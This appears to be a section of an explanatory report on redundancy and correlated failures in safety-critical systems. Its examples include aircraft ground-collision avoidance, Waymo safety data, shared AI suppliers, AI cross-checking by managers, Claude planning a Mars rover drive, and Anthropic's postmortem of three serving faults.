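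By April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center had credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The 12 F-16s carried 13 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Both totals may have risen since.

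These saves are good evidence for the system itself because investigators can examine each one. In 2020 two pilots passed out over Nevada, and the system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Safety Center told Popular Science that they would have acted too late to recover on their own.

It is harder to establish how often the newer system has taken over unnecessarily, because none of the sources cited here gives a count. Air Combat Command says one of the system's design rules is to activate only when required. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that the older system, which could only warn, sometimes gave pull-up warnings for no reason. Saving 15 aircraft would be an excellent result if there had been 15 needless recoveries, but if there had been 15,000, pilots might start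 switching the system off. Defence Blog reports that they can already override it.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras, radar and laser sensors, and can pull over or stop if they cannot continue safely. Waymo (2026) compares their record with that of human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles through March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The figures include every crash, regardless of fault.

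Waymo's dashboard reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes for the taxis and about 50 for human drivers. Chance can change a count as small as 3 considerably. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo's summary, the taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

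These are strong results for the whole system, but they do not show how much the redundancy contributed. Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers, who have no laser sensors and may also be drunk, tired or speeding. A computer does not get drunk or tired and can be programmed to drive cautiously, so it might do better than they do even with only one kind of sensor. Waymo could measure the contribution of redundancy by replaying recorded drives in simulation with one kind of sensor switched off and counting the extra collisions.

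Crash rates also leave out some failures that affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at the same time that some had to wait for a response.

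Extra sensors could not have prevented this, because the cars all followed the same rule and relied on the same limited number of staff. The pharmacist who receives every referral from the dose assistant is a similar bottleneck.

### Suppliers shared by separate systems

Those taxis belonged to one company, so it was easy to see what they shared. Researchers from the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group argue in *The AI Resilience Challenge* that systems from different companies can also share suppliers or weaknesses. The university announced the report in November (*AI Resilience*, 2026).

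Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) describes the report's two mechanisms. "Concentration" means that many organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so one outage affects them all. "Correlation" means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic, even if their suppliers differ.

Correlation is harder to notice because there may be no single breakdown. The researchers expect it to appear as a pattern in insurance claims, complaints, regulatory action and lawsuits at unconnected organisations. For example, ten hospitals might buy dose assistants from different companies, and all the assistants might recommend too little meropenem for children on dialysis. If each hospital treats one or two such children a year, the hospitals are unlikely to see the pattern unless they pool their records.

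The study is based on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own managers. Zurich also commissioned the study, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out how failures might spread, but not how often they do. Moneycab reports the conclusion that using several suppliers gives a false sense of security. This conclusion is too strong if it means that variety does not help, since using different models reduced shared errors in most of the experiments described earlier.

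A buyer may not know which models and infrastructure its AI suppliers share. In an IBM survey described by TechInformed, only 9% of executives claimed an excellent understanding of their dependence on AI suppliers, models and infrastructure. IBM sells services in this area, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A hospital could ask each supplier which language model and cloud provider its product uses. It might find that its assistant and the separate product it bought to check the assistant use the same model.

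Incident databases cannot yet fill the gap. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling, also of St. Gallen, of four such databases. Reported cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database, but Eling warns that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting.

In one database, physical harm was more than twice as common in incidents involving systems without human oversight as in those with full supervision. This does not show that supervision prevented harm, because unsupervised systems may more often be vehicles or robots, which can injure people directly, while supervised ones may more often produce text.

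### Managers who check one AI with another

Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI in which 36% said they cross-checked AI output with a different AI tool and only 29% said they verified output most of the time. More than half (56%) had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

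Woollacott does not give the number of people surveyed, and the answers depend on what managers noticed and were willing to admit. The published results do not compare managers who cross-check with those who don't. They show that the practice is common among those surveyed, but the article's phrase "an accident waiting to happen" is a prediction.

A manager can check one tool's answer by putting the original question to a second tool, without the first answer, and comparing the two. If the manager instead pastes in the first answer and asks whether it is right, the second tool may accept it. Even two separate answers can share an error, so a manager with access to the contract or accounts in question would do better to check those.

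### A route planned by Claude on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used different kinds of checks when they had a language model plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so they cannot steer the rover as it moves. They send a complete route and see the result later. A mistake can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

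For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, the engineers gave Anthropic's Claude orbital images, ground-slope data and information from years of earlier driving. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers then ran the commands through their everyday simulation of the rover. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the simulation covered more than 500,000 variables and was meant to ensure that the commands would work with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation calculated where the rover would be and checked the route for hazards.

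People also reviewed the plan and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the rover's drivers split it more precisely than Claude had. Ground-level photographs showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. Claude had not seen those photographs, and a second language model given only the orbital images would have lacked the same information. NASA JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" can therefore apply only to the draft.

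Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, by the testing formula used earlier. Neither Anthropic nor NASA JPL reports how much Claude's plans varied when engineers repeated the request, or whether any drafts failed in simulation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the simulation prevented an accident or Claude's plans were safe anyway.

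The engineers also had an easy fallback, since they could leave the rover parked while they worked on a better plan.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

The most directly relevant record concerns Claude's ordinary users. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. The company describes them in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

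| Fault | What went wrong | Dates in 2025 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | Servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
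| Missing tokens | A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. These figures do not measure how many answers were wrong, and Anthropic does not report whether anyone came to harm.

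The fault with missing tokens dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. The software narrows the choice to the most probable tokens before Claude draws the next one, but parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround.

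In August 2025 the company rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the shortcut. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model settings, and could also depend on which operations ran before it or whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

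This kind of fault is more dangerous than the rounding differences described at the start, which usually matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose a dosing assistant gives "1,000" a probability of 0.95 and "400" a probability of 0.05. Rounding would almost never reverse that order. But if the software loses the top token, the assistant writes "400", even at temperature 0.

### Why the existing checks missed them

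Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tries changes on a small group of users first. It says that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A benchmark could easily miss the routing fault in its early weeks. As a rough calculation, suppose Claude normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. Chance alone typically moves that score by about 1.3 percentage points. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if every one of those answers was wrong.

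User reports were also hard to interpret. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Users began to complain in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month. It finished correcting the routing on every platform on 18 September, more than six weeks after the fault began.

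Repeating a question in the same conversation would have been a poor check on the routing fault, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. A doctor who asked Claude to confirm a dose could have received both answers from that server.

Sending the question to the same model through another company would have worked better. Amazon and Google also offer Claude on their platforms, and the faults that caused corrupted output and missing tokens affected neither. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Comparing two copies of one model on different platforms can therefore expose a fault in how one of them runs, although both will still share any errors the model has learned.

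Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and switched from an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens to an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

A hospital could run a similar test by sending the assistant the same 50 past cases every day. If the assistant normally gives the same answers each time, any changed answer is a sign that something in the system has changed. A fault that altered 5% of answers at random would have a 92% chance of showing up on the first day. But if 10 of the 50 answers differ on an ordinary day, one or two more would not stand out.
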